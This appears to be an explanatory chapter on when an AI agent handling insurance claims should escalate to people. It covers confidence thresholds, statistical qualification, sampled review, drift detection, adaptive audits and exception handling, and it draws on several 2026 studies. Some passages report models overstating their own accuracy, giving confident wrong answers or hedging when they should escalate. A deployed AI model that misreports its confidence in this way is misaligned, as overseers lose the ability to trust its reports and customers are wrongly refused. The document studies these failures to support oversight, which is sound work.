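Scores that rank cases correctly but misstate their accuracy are easier to fix than scores that rank cases in the wrong order. The insurer can have experts check a sample of past decisions and replace each raw score with the accuracy they find at that score. If decisions scored 99% turn out to be right 95% of the time, the insurer treats them as 95% and escalates them. The main difficulty is measuring accuracy precisely enough near the threshold. To estimate an accuracy of 97.5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the insurer needs about 940 checked claims with scores in that narrow range. This method cannot correct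 a score that ranks cases in the wrong order.

Some models now state their confidence about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been in a particular place could answer. It scored each answer by the squared gap between stated confidence and result, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both averaged 0.103, against 0.105 for a volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models tested, did worst at 0.367. A company that changes to a newer or cheaper model should therefore expect to set its confidence threshold again.

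### Thresholds that models bring with them

A company might tell its agent to ask for help when unsure instead of setting a numeric confidence threshold. The agent would then apply a threshold that nobody at the company had chosen.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured such implicit thresholds in eight models from four families. The models predicted recorded human choices, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan and whether readers found a comment toxic. Each case came with a hint about how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then chose to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers used the way escalation changed with the accuracy in the hints to estimate the accuracy level at which each model would escalate half the time.

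That level ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted the result. GPT-5-nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. Since the basic instructions did not mention costs, none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its agent's threshold from 91% to 53% without changing the instructions. At the insurer, a claim with a 53% chance of being correct carries an expected loss of $94, while a review costs $5.

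The researchers also removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments.

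Better instructions improved the models' decisions. The models were next told that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which means they should act only when their chance of being right is above 75%. The test measured how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
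| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked better still. After being trained to read the accuracy from the hint, work out the expected cost and choose, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training examples. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to calculate the expected cost, but not to judge when it was likely to be wrong. Ordinary code can do that calculation, so the insurer should keep the threshold in code and use the model only to produce the score.

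These were mostly small or older models, and all the tasks were yes-or-no predictions, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The newer *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) also tested openly available models, using 400 simulated healthcare episodes. The models did well when the information was complete and consistent, but often failed to escalate when it was not. Contradictory records caused far more trouble than outdated summaries. Some models answered despite the contradiction, while others gave a hedged answer instead of escalating. Telling the models to consider uncertainty sometimes made the results worse.

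### Qualifying a threshold on labelled cases

Before relying on a threshold, the insurer needs evidence about the decisions that the threshold would release. Experts can provide it by labelling a random sample of those decisions as right or wrong. If the error rate among released decisions were exactly at the insurer's limit, the number of errors in the sample would follow a binomial distribution. The insurer approves the threshold only if, at that rate, the experts would be unlikely to find as few errors as they did.

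If a single release rule is fixed in advance, showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the decisions it releases are wrong takes 59 labeled decisions with no errors, 93 with one error, or 124 with two. The calculation is the same as for clean tests before deployment. The labeled decisions must be ones the rule would release, so if it releases a quarter of all cases, the agent has to work through about 236 cases to produce 59 of them.

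A 5% limit would not help the insurer, because its agent gets only 2% of decisions wrong with no threshold. Meeting a 1% limit takes 299 labeled decisions with no errors. The released-error rate in the earlier example was 0.67%, within the limit, but a sample of 299 would be free of errors only about 13% of the time. For an 80% chance of approval, the insurer would need roughly 5,000 labels, which would cost $25,000. The threshold saves $23,000 a day, so the insurer would recover that cost in about a day.

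Trying several threshold rules and keeping the best one also raises the risk of approving a bad rule by luck. If 30 rules all had error rates exactly at the limit, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 79% of the time. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, guard against this with the Holm correction. In its basic form, it ranks the rules from strongest evidence to weakest. With 30 rules, the first must pass a test 30 times as strict as usual, the second a test 29 times as strict, and so on until one fails. The chance of approving any bad rule then stays below the chosen level, even if the rules are tested on the same labels. Cho and Sun use a weighted version that makes approval easier for the rules likely to automate the most.

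Cho and Sun applied the method to 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports. One model answered, a stronger one scored the answer and gave feedback, and the first could revise its answer for up to ten rounds. Accuracy rose from 53.6% in the first round to 88.7% in the tenth. They combined three possible thresholds with ten possible limits on rounds to make 30 rules. They set a limit of 5% on released errors, required 90% confidence, and repeated the whole procedure 30 times for each number of labels.

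The average automation rate on new questions rose from 2.50% with 1,000 labels to 24.17% with 5,000, while released errors stayed near 1.20% throughout. The rate rose because the procedure approved a rule more often, not because the system improved or the rules became more permissive. At both sizes, the approved rule was nearly always the same one, which required a perfect score within ten rounds and automated 25% of questions. With 1,000 labels, it passed in three of 30 repetitions, and the other 27 sent every question to people. With 5,000, it passed in 29.

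Cho and Sun used much of their labelling to search for a threshold that worked. They assigned questions to the three thresholds at random, so most labels went to answers that only the looser thresholds would have released. If they had fixed the successful rule in advance, labelling about 200 of the answers it released would have been enough to approve it roughly 96% of the time. A company can reduce the number of new labels it needs by choosing a rule on old cases and using the new labels only to test that rule.

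Simpler rules that relied on repeated high scores did worse. Releasing an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77% to 87% of questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring consecutive perfect scores kept errors within the limit but automated at most 1.3% of questions.

On 1,676 harder questions, even 800 labels never led to an approval at the 5% limit, although the best rule had an error rate of only about 1.5%. Cho and Sun prove that some of this labeling is unavoidable. Whatever method the company uses, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, so a more accurate agent needs fewer labels to be approved. In their simulations, narrowing the gap from five points to one raised the requirement from 600 labels to 16,300.

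Like any test result, the guarantee holds only on average, and only for the same system and similar cases. The "expert evaluations" in this study were answers from a published test set, which the researchers corrected after excluding 377 questions they could not settle. Experts at an insurer would disagree with one another and make mistakes, and an error rate of 1% is hard to confirm with labels that are wrong 1% of the time.

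### How much review a threshold saves

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study from the AI data company Scale AI, compared 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One audit asked whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers chose a threshold for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They measured the reliability of people and AI together:

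reliability = (automation rate × accuracy of released cases) + (escalated share × accuracy after review)

Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence scores were better at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.601 for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well the scores ranked the cases, so a company that chooses an agent by accuracy alone may end up with one that needs more human review.

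The 76% accuracy target is low. Based on the published figures, about 16% of the cases Sonnet 5 released were wrong, as were about 22% of those GPT-5.4 released. Sending a random fifth of Sonnet 5's cases to reviewers who are right 90% of the time would also give an average accuracy of 76%. Using the scores to select cases did considerably better, with an estimated accuracy of 85.6% for Sonnet 5 when 29.6% of cases were reviewed. Random selection would need about 75% review to match that. The selected policies exceeded the target because the researchers aimed five points above it and required the lower end of a confidence range, not just the estimate, to reach 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it.

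Chatrath and colleagues used no real reviewers and instead assumed that 90% of escalated cases would end correctly, which also capped every system's reliability at 90%. They calculated that, to qualify, Sonnet 5 needed at least 67.7% of its escalated cases to end correctly and GPT-5.4 needed 80.5%. If Sonnet 5 was equally accurate in both halves of the data, about 46% of the cases it escalated were already right. Reviewers who corrected a third of the remaining errors would raise that to 64%, which is too low for Sonnet 5 to qualify.

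Coarse scores also wasted reviewers' time. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values across all its cases, which left few possible thresholds. No threshold met the requirement on the first half of the data, so people had to review every case.

Stricter error limits leave fewer decisions to automate. Even in the best runs of the study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, only 11% to 20% of marks could be released without review at an error rate of 5%. Of the stated-confidence and token-probability scores, 86% exceeded 80%, so a teacher who set the threshold at 80% would have released most of the mistakes. These were older models that marked about 70% to 80% of answers correctly. The insurer starts from 98%, so the study's percentages do not apply to it, but it also has to check how its scores are distributed before choosing a threshold.

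Liu and Du's sales assistant combines thresholds with fixed rules. In 1,512 simulated decisions about price quotes, code sent 42.5% straight to a manager because the discount was too large or the profit margin too small. The assistant settled another 38.0% automatically and referred the remaining 19.5% to the salesperson. On the decisions it settled, it was as accurate as the pricing rules alone (89.4%), but fewer of its commitments later fell below the minimum margin (15, compared with 26 under the rules). Liu and Du had set the thresholds to allow at most 10% errors, but 10.6% of the settled decisions were wrong. Chance could explain an overshoot that small, but they had no qualification test to protect against a larger one.

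### Errors made with confidence

In the same simulation, 49 risky decisions broke none of the fixed rules. The assistant sent 34 of them to a person and missed the other 15. A confidence threshold can stop a wrong decision only if that decision has a low confidence score.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models three times on each of 41 questions about invented finance and insurance files. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5%, and got 17% of them wrong. A 90% threshold would have released every error. Claude Fable 5 was wrong 13 times, and the same threshold would have escalated 26 of its answers, including eight of the errors, but released the other five errors.

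When Sánchez added irrelevant files, 72% of the wrong answers from six models came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. That share is uncertain because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their wording. Revised scoring lowers it to about 50%, so confident errors were still common. The six models also tended to fail on the same questions.

The insurer has this problem even with perfectly calibrated scores. In the earlier example, 40 of the 200 daily errors are among the 8,000 claims scored 99.5%. Raising the threshold enough to catch them would mean spending $40,000 on reviews to prevent $8,000 in losses. With less accurate scores, there could be many more errors among the high-scoring claims.

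A misread date on the suitcase receipt could be one of these errors. Every later step is consistent with the misreading, so nothing lowers the confidence score, and the wrong refusal may score 99.5%. The system then releases it along with the agent's other high-scoring decisions, and no handler will see it unless someone compares the date with a separate record or picks the claim at random.

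## Reviewing a sample of decisions

Random sampling is as likely to pick the suitcase claim as any other, whatever score the agent gave it. Suppose the insurer relies on sampled review alone, and its agent settles all 10,000 claims a day. Each day, handlers redo the decisions on 300 randomly chosen claims, which takes 30 hours and costs $1,500. If they notice every error in the sample, they find about six of the day's 200 wrong decisions.

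Reviewing a sample is a poor way to correct errors. Even if the insurer recovered the full $200 each time, six corrections would be worth $1,200, less than the reviews cost, and the other 194 errors would go uncorrected. The insurer is paying mainly for an estimate of the error rate, a warning when the rate changes, and examples of errors that raised no alarm.

The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is about

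1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the error rate and n is the number of claims checked. With p at 2% and n at 300, it is 1.6 percentage points. The exact interval for six errors is lopsided, from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so one day's sample can barely tell a good agent from a poor one. A week's 2,100 claims narrow the margin to 0.6 points, and 30 days' to 0.3. The margin depends on the number of claims checked and hardly at all on the share, so 300 claims out of a million would tell the insurer almost as much.

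### Factory lots and company accounts

Factories and armies have long inspected samples to decide whether to buy goods. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) describes the method. An inspector divides production into lots, draws units at random from each lot and counts the defective ones. If the count reaches a fixed number, the inspector rejects the whole lot.

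This kind of sampling can stop defects that nobody inspected, because the lot isn't released until the inspector has finished. The insurer could do the same by holding each day's decisions until the evening and releasing them only if the 300 sampled claims contained fewer than 12 errors.

| True error rate | Chance of holding the day's decisions |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 3% | 19% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% |

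The rule would almost always stop a severe failure, such as a faulty update that made 10% of decisions wrong, but it would usually miss a rise in the error rate to 3%. It would also make every customer wait up to a day.

Auditors use samples to judge accounts that they cannot read in full. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has them examine every item that is too important to leave to sampling and sample from the rest. The insurer, for example, might review every payment above $5,000. Every remaining item must have a chance of being selected, and the auditor projects the errors found in the sample onto all the remaining items. If a 3% sample of one day's remaining payments contains six errors costing $1,200 in total, the projected loss for that day is $40,000.

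The sample must also come from a list that could contain the error. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who samples recorded purchases and so can never find an unrecorded one. An insurer that sampled only its payments would miss every wrongly refused claim, and no list of decisions would include the claims that the upload form lost.

### How long a change takes to show

If the agent's error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the daily sample will contain nine errors on average instead of six. But even at 2%, about one day in seven will have nine or more, so one such day is weak evidence that the rate has risen. Over six days the sample covers 1,800 claims, with 36 errors expected at 2% and 54 at 3%. If the insurer sets the alarm at 48 errors, it will go off about 3% of the time when the rate is still 2% and about 80% of the time when the rate has risen to 3%.

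The insurer needs six days if it already knows the old rate precisely. If it has to estimate that rate from an equally long sample, it needs about 13 days before the change and 13 after. At $20,000 a day, the extra errors would cost $120,000 in six days and $260,000 in 13.

Reviewing 1,000 claims a day would cut the six days to two and save about $80,000 each time such a rise occurred. But it would cost another $3,500 a day, so it is worthwhile only if these rises occur more often than about every three weeks. Reviewing a small sample and enlarging it when something looks wrong is usually better value.

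Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a much larger system. Every day, Pinterest, the image-sharing service, samples what its users saw and estimates what share of views went to content that breaks its rules. To compare one week with another, they use a rule of thumb for the smallest relative change that the sample will reveal 80% of the time:

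0.76 × (daily margin of error / usual rate)

For the insurer, this is 0.76 × 1.6/2, or about 60%, a rise from 2% to 3.2%. Pinterest can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% because a language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case because it assumes that each day's random variation is independent of the next day's.

Small faults are harder to detect. Suppose an airline redesigns its damage report, and the agent confuses the day with the month and wrongly refuses all 50 claims a day that include the new form. The overall error rate rises to about 2.5%, and reviewing the sample would take about 22 days to reveal the increase. By then the agent would have refused 1,100 valid claims. If the new form causes errors in only 20% of those 50 claims, the overall rate rises to 2.09%, and detecting the increase would take almost two years.

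Handlers can find the fault much sooner by looking at the individual errors. When all 50 claims are wrong, the daily sample includes one or two of them, so handlers who write down the cause of each error will have about ten swapped dates after a week. If they record only "right" or "wrong", they will see only slightly more errors than usual.

### What changed

Drift is a change over time in the cases, the model or its surroundings that makes earlier evidence less reliable. A rise in the sampled error rate does not show which of these has changed, or whether reviewers have become stricter.

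The error rate can change when the mix of claims changes, even if the agent performs the same on each kind. In the earlier test, a quarter of the claims had handwritten receipts. The agent got 6% of those wrong and 0.67% of the claims with printed receipts, for an overall error rate of 2%. If handwritten receipts grew to 35% of claims, the overall rate would rise to about 2.5%.

The insurer can separate the causes by keeping a fixed set of old claims with agreed answers. If the agent now does worse on that set, the model, its instructions or its tools have changed. If the agent does as well as before but live errors have risen, the claims have probably changed. The insurer can also give its handlers some of the old claims without telling them. If the handlers now mark as wrong decisions they used to accept, the standard has changed.

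At Pinterest, changes in how the labelling model applies a policy and in the topics people post about often move the daily estimate more than sampling error does. When an alert fires, the system therefore relabels the same items, and experts examine those that most influence the estimate before anyone accepts the change as real. Dobi and colleagues point out that a larger sample does not help when the problem is inconsistent labelling.

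### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a stratified sample, the insurer divides claims into groups and draws at random from each. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, samples its claims this way. Its administrator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has an independent contractor review about 37,500 claims for each reporting period, including denied ones. According to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, the improper payment rate for fiscal year 2025 was 6.55%, based on a reporting period from July 2023 to June 2024. The rate was 3.15% for hospital inpatient payments and 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies. These rates do not measure fraud, because improper payments include some for which the provider sent no supporting records. Until 2002, government auditors sampled only about 6,000 claims, which CMS says was too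 few to produce rates by type of service.

A plain random sample of 300 claims includes about 75 handwritten receipts. If the insurer instead draws 150 claims from each stratum, its margin of error for the overall error rate falls from 1.6 points to 1.4. Strata also help the insurer notice a change. Suppose the rise to 3% comes entirely from handwritten receipts, whose error rate goes from 6% to 10%. By reviewing 150 handwritten claims a day, the insurer will usually detect this within three days, half the time it would take using the overall rate.

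The insurer must weight each group's error rate by its share of all claims. The 300 sampled claims will contain about one error on printed receipts and nine on handwritten ones. The weighted error rate is 0.75 × 0.67% + 0.25 × 6%, which is 2%. Dividing the ten errors by 300 would incorrectly give 3.3%.

Risk-targeted sampling concentrates review on the decisions that seem most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of confidence scores, the 1,000 claims that scored below the 97.5% threshold contained 140 errors, while the other 9,000 contained 60. If the insurer used the scores only to choose claims for review after payment, it could divide 300 reviews in several ways.

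| Sample | Low-scoring claims | High-scoring claims | Errors found | Unweighted error rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 270 | 6 | 2% | 2% ± 1.6 points |
| Targeted only | 300 | 0 | 42 | 14% | None |
| Mixed | 100 | 200 | 15 | 5.1% | 2% ± 1.2 points |

The targeted sample finds seven times as many errors as the random one, but its 14% error rate applies only to low-scoring claims. The mixed sample corrects this bias by weighting each error by one divided by its claim's chance of selection. Handlers check one in 10 low-scoring claims and one in 45 high-scoring claims, so each error counts as 10 in the first group and 45 in the second. The estimate is (14 × 10) + (1.33 × 45), or about 200 wrong decisions. Weighting cannot correct the targeted-only sample, because high-scoring claims had no chance of selection.

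Pinterest's system uses the same principle with a continuous score. An item's chance of selection grows with its views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps that chance above zero for every item. For three policies, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In simulations, weakening the risk score widened the confidence interval by up to 63% but left the average estimate almost unchanged. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the interval, because a few unlikely selections then received very large weights. At the most extreme setting, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at the recommended one.

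Targeted review is clearly better than random sampling when the aim is to correct errors. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to identify from 136 patients' records when each patient began a new course of treatment. Clinicians reviewed patients until no more than 5% of the results were wrong. They had to review 46% of the patients when the paper's system chose which to review, 62% when patients were chosen by the model's confidence, and 82% in random order.

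Targeted samples can badly misrepresent how well a system works overall. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) audited a program that flags unsupported claims in chatbots' answers. For answers to a neutral follow-up question, another model agreed with 67% of the program's flags in a sample weighted toward difficult cases, but with 96% in a representative sample. Averages can also hide variation. In the representative sample, the program agreed with the other model on 92% of answers overall, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how users had phrased the question. These rates are rough because there were only 48 answers per phrasing.

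The insurer can also combine a small sample of human reviews with an automated screen of every claim, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes for expert ratings. Handlers' reviews show how often flagged and unflagged decisions are wrong, and the insurer applies those rates to the day's total count of each. With the screen from the earlier example, which catches 90% of errors and flags 5% of correct decisions, 300 random reviews give an estimate about as precise as 390 would without the screen.

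### Keeping some review random

Tax authorities face the same choice between catching the most errors and estimating the total. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), presents a way of choosing audits that recovers about as much money as comparable methods while giving an unbiased estimate of unpaid tax. The IRS had earlier let its random measurement lapse, and as of 2002 it had not measured compliance on any returns for tax years after 1988. It feared that it had become worse at targeting audits, according to *Tax Administration*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. It planned to review 49,000 randomly selected returns out of more than 129 million.

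Insurers that use a confidence threshold have particular reason to sample the claims they would otherwise never review. In the earlier example, handlers see none of the 8,000 claims that score 99.5%. If those scores are right, a random daily sample of 300 should contain one or two errors, and will contain five or more on only about one day in 50. If the true error rate in the group is 2%, the sample will contain five or more on about seven days in ten. A day or two of review can therefore reveal badly wrong scores among the highest-scoring claims, where a mistake does the most damage.

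Targeted samples also have the same blind spots as the risk score, just as flagged claims have those of the screen. Any later score trained on those reviews will have them too. Random selection is the only part of the design that does not depend on guessing where the errors are.

### Looking at the results every day

The six-day calculation assumed that the insurer would check the results once, on the sixth day. In practice a manager checks every morning, and each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real change. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied daily to the running total, has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated 200 checks of six equally good models. Standard methods set to a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly ranked some models above others in 30% to 51% of runs, while a test designed for repeated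 checks did so in 1.6%.

Tests of this kind are called anytime-valid, because their false-alarm rate holds whenever the user stops. One way to build them is to treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose the insurer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the error rate is 3%, not 2%. After each reviewed claim it multiplies its money by the probability of that result at 3% divided by the probability at 2%:

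- A wrong decision multiplies the money by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5.
- A correct decision multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

If the error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is (0.02 × 1.5) + (0.98 × 0.97/0.98), which is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches $20 to one in 20, however often the insurer checks, so the insurer can raise the alarm at $20 and keep its 5% false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 3% from the start, the money grows by about 0.22% per claim and reaches $20 after roughly five days.

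Drift usually begins later. With this simple bet, the insurer will typically have lost nearly all its money after 30 days at 2%, and it will then need about another month at 3% to reach $20. It can avoid this delay by dividing the $1 into 60 equal stakes and starting a new bet on each of the next 60 days. The stake placed on the day of the change has lost nothing, and it reaches $20 within about 11 days on average.

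The same idea works for estimates. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. The insurer can therefore publish a new interval every day and act on any of them. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes similar methods for checking whether lenders' models still predict defaults correctly.

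### Following a suspicion

Reviewers also want to choose which cases to check next based on what they have found. A handler who finds two swapped dates, for example, will pull more claims with the same form. Ordinary tests do not allow for this, but *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting method to this kind of search. The auditor may use everything seen so far to choose each group to check, draws a fresh case from that group, and may stop at any point.

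The audit keeps two accounts. The first grows with evidence that the system performs below a set standard on some group that makes up at least a set share of cases. The second opens after a fixed number of checks and grows with evidence that the auditor's search is not finding such a group. The audit ends when either account reaches $20, and the system fails if it is the first account and passes if it is the second.

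Zhou and colleagues tried this on a language-model system that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing or use drugs. People had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time by category. The researchers set the standard at 83%, which the overall figure would have met. Their automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from the wording of the queries to concentrate on the weak ones. The best version of the test detected the failure with fewer checks than versions that followed a fixed sampling plan, unless that plan already accounted for the weak categories.

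In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 checks. The insurer could detect its swapped dates as quickly. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of up to 10% in any one group and bets that the rate is 50%. Each wrong decision multiplies its money by five, so if the first two fresh claims with the new form are both wrong, it has $25 and can stop. Telling a 2% error rate from a 3% one would still take more than 1,000 claims, because errors are rare at those rates whichever test is used. Zhou and colleagues also looked only for groups that make up at least 5% of cases, and the 50 affected claims make up 0.5%.

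Auditors cannot estimate the average error rate from an adaptive audit, because they deliberately look for bad cases. A pass also means little if the auditor searches badly. In simulations of a system with a weakness built into its chemistry answers, auditors who followed fixed plans often missed the weakness and passed the system. An insurer needs a random sample to estimate the overall rate and can use adaptive checks to follow up on problems found in the sample.

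### Testing the reviewers

All these estimates treat the handler's answer as correct. But someone can examine every item and still not recognise an error, which auditors call nonsampling risk. The IRS allows for this when it estimates unpaid tax from random audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that adjusting for what examiners failed to detect nearly doubles one of the IRS's estimates.

The insurer can make a similar adjustment by planting known errors (seeded errors) among the claims for review. If its handlers catch 75% of the planted errors and report six other errors in 300 claims, the sample probably contained eight such errors, a rate of about 2.7%.

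The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), three Claude models searched a software project's rules for statements that were no longer true. On average, they found 65% to 83% of the planted errors but only 26% to 50% of the 47 real ones. Nine attempts combined missed 12 of the real errors. This study tested only AI reviewers on one project, but invented errors may also be too obvious to human reviewers. If the insurer's handlers caught only half of the real errors, six reported errors would mean an error rate of 4%, not 2.7%.

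Past mistakes found through appeals make better seeded cases than invented ones, once someone has changed the names and dates. Seeded cases should appear at random, look like any other claim, and include each type of error about as often as it occurs in practice.

The insurer should plant correct decisions too, to measure how often handlers wrongly object. If they object to 1% of correct decisions, a sample of 300 claims produces about three false errors. That is a minor problem when the sample also contains six real errors. But once the screen has cut the released-error rate to 0.21%, 300 claims contain less than one real error on average, so most reported errors are false. Dobi and colleagues show that when violations are rare, false positives distort the estimate far more than missed violations do. So few errors are reported that a second handler can check them all with little work.

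### Complaints, appeals and returned payments

Some errors become apparent later, when a customer appeals, a bank returns a payment, or an airline disputes the damage. This can happen with any of the 10,000 claims, including the 9,700 that no handler sampled.

Complaints are a poor measure of the error rate. For example, few customers complain about being paid too much. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that were of harmful content was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports, partly because people do not report content they went looking for.

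Delay can also make recent decisions look better than they are. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 claims a day, a fifth of those customers appeal successfully, and half of those appeals arrive within two weeks. Appeals then reveal 10 of each day's wrong refusals within two weeks and 20 eventually. A manager who compares this month's refusals with last spring's will see fewer known errors this month, even though the error rate has not changed. A fair comparison allows each group of decisions the same time for errors to surface, for example by counting only successful appeals that arrive within 14 days of refusal.

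Appeals can also show how well reviewers catch real errors. The insurer in this example upholds about 600 appeals a month, and handlers sample 3% of claims. If handlers never caught a wrong refusal, about 18 of those appeals would concern claims they had already reviewed. If they catch and correct 75% of wrong refusals, that number should fall to four or five. A higher number suggests that the planted errors were too easy to catch.

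### When to tighten review or stop release

A sample protects customers only if a bad result changes what happens next, and managers who choose the response after seeing the result will be tempted to explain it away. The Department of Defense standard fixed the responses in advance. If two of any five consecutive lots failed, inspectors moved to tightened inspection. They could return to normal inspection after five accepted lots in a row. After five failures under tightened inspection, they stopped accepting lots until the manufacturer had corrected the problem. The department cancelled the standard in 1995, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (NOTICE 1)* (1995), but its successor, *MIL-STD-1916*, has similar rules and also requires the manufacturer to correct the cause before inspection returns to normal.

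The insurer could count any day with 12 or more errors in the sample as a failure. At a 2% error rate, two failures would fall within five days less than once a year. At 5%, they would usually do so within three days. Together with the other tests, this gives a set of rules that the insurer can write down before launch:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Two failed days out of five, or a bet that reaches $20 | Review 1,000 claims a day until someone has found and corrected the cause |
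| Good evidence that a group's error rate exceeds 3.3% | Send that group of claims to handlers |
| One error that the insurer has declared intolerable, such as a payment of 1,000 times the right amount | Stop that kind of payment at once |
| Repeated failures under tightened review | Stop automatic release |

If handlers catch 75% of errors, a $5 check pays for itself when the error rate exceeds 3.3%. On these figures, claims with handwritten receipts should never have been released automatically. A sample cannot provide the limit for a single intolerable error, because it would miss the error 97% of the time. That limit needs an automated check on every payment, and the sample only shows whether the check is working.

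*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes similar consequences for AI companies. Independent auditors would pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. A failed audit would pause the work and every release that depends on it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything and require the team to withdraw its earlier releases. No company has reported using the scheme, so its effects are unknown, but it specifies who must stop and what they must fix before they resume.

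When the insurer stops releasing its agent's decisions, it also needs enough handlers to decide those claims the same day. If it withholds only the 50 claims with the new damage form from the agent, one handler can decide them all in five hours. If it withholds all 10,000 of the day's claims, its 50 handlers can decide only 3,500, and the queue grows by 6,500 customers each day.

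## Handling exceptions

An exception is a case that the normal process cannot complete or is not allowed to complete, so it is handled separately. An insurance claim is an exception if the software's confidence is below the insurer's threshold, or if the receipt is missing, even when the confidence is 99.9%. *Workflow Exception Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, 2006) sorts the exceptions in business software into five groups, none of which depends on the software's confidence in its answer: a failed step, a missed deadline, an unavailable person or data source, an outside event, and a broken constraint.

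For an AI system that makes decisions, it helps to sort exceptions by what would resolve them.

| Kind | Example | Who can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The customer sent no receipt | The customer |
| Failed rule | The date of loss differs from the date in the airline's report | A handler, or an engineer if the software is at fault |
| Policy conflict | One clause covers damage in transit and another excludes wheels and frames | Someone with authority to interpret the policy |
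| Unfamiliar case | The suitcase has a motor and a battery | An experienced handler |
| Required approval | Company rules send a customer's third claim in a year to a senior handler | The senior handler |

The agent could be highly confident in all five examples, and in the last its confidence would be justified. Oracle's *workflow agents need escalation paths not just happy paths*, a post for the software company's customers, treats approval as a normal stage of a workflow rather than an error. Not every exception needs escalation. If two suppliers have the same name, for instance, Oracle advises asking the user which one they meant.

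*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types of exception drawn from 55 studies of AI agents. The list includes misread text, outdated memory, unavailable tools and stopping too early, but has no entry for low confidence. The paper also warns that an exception may surface far from its cause. If the payment system rejects a payment because the policy has expired, retrying won't help when the cause is a date the agent misread three steps earlier.

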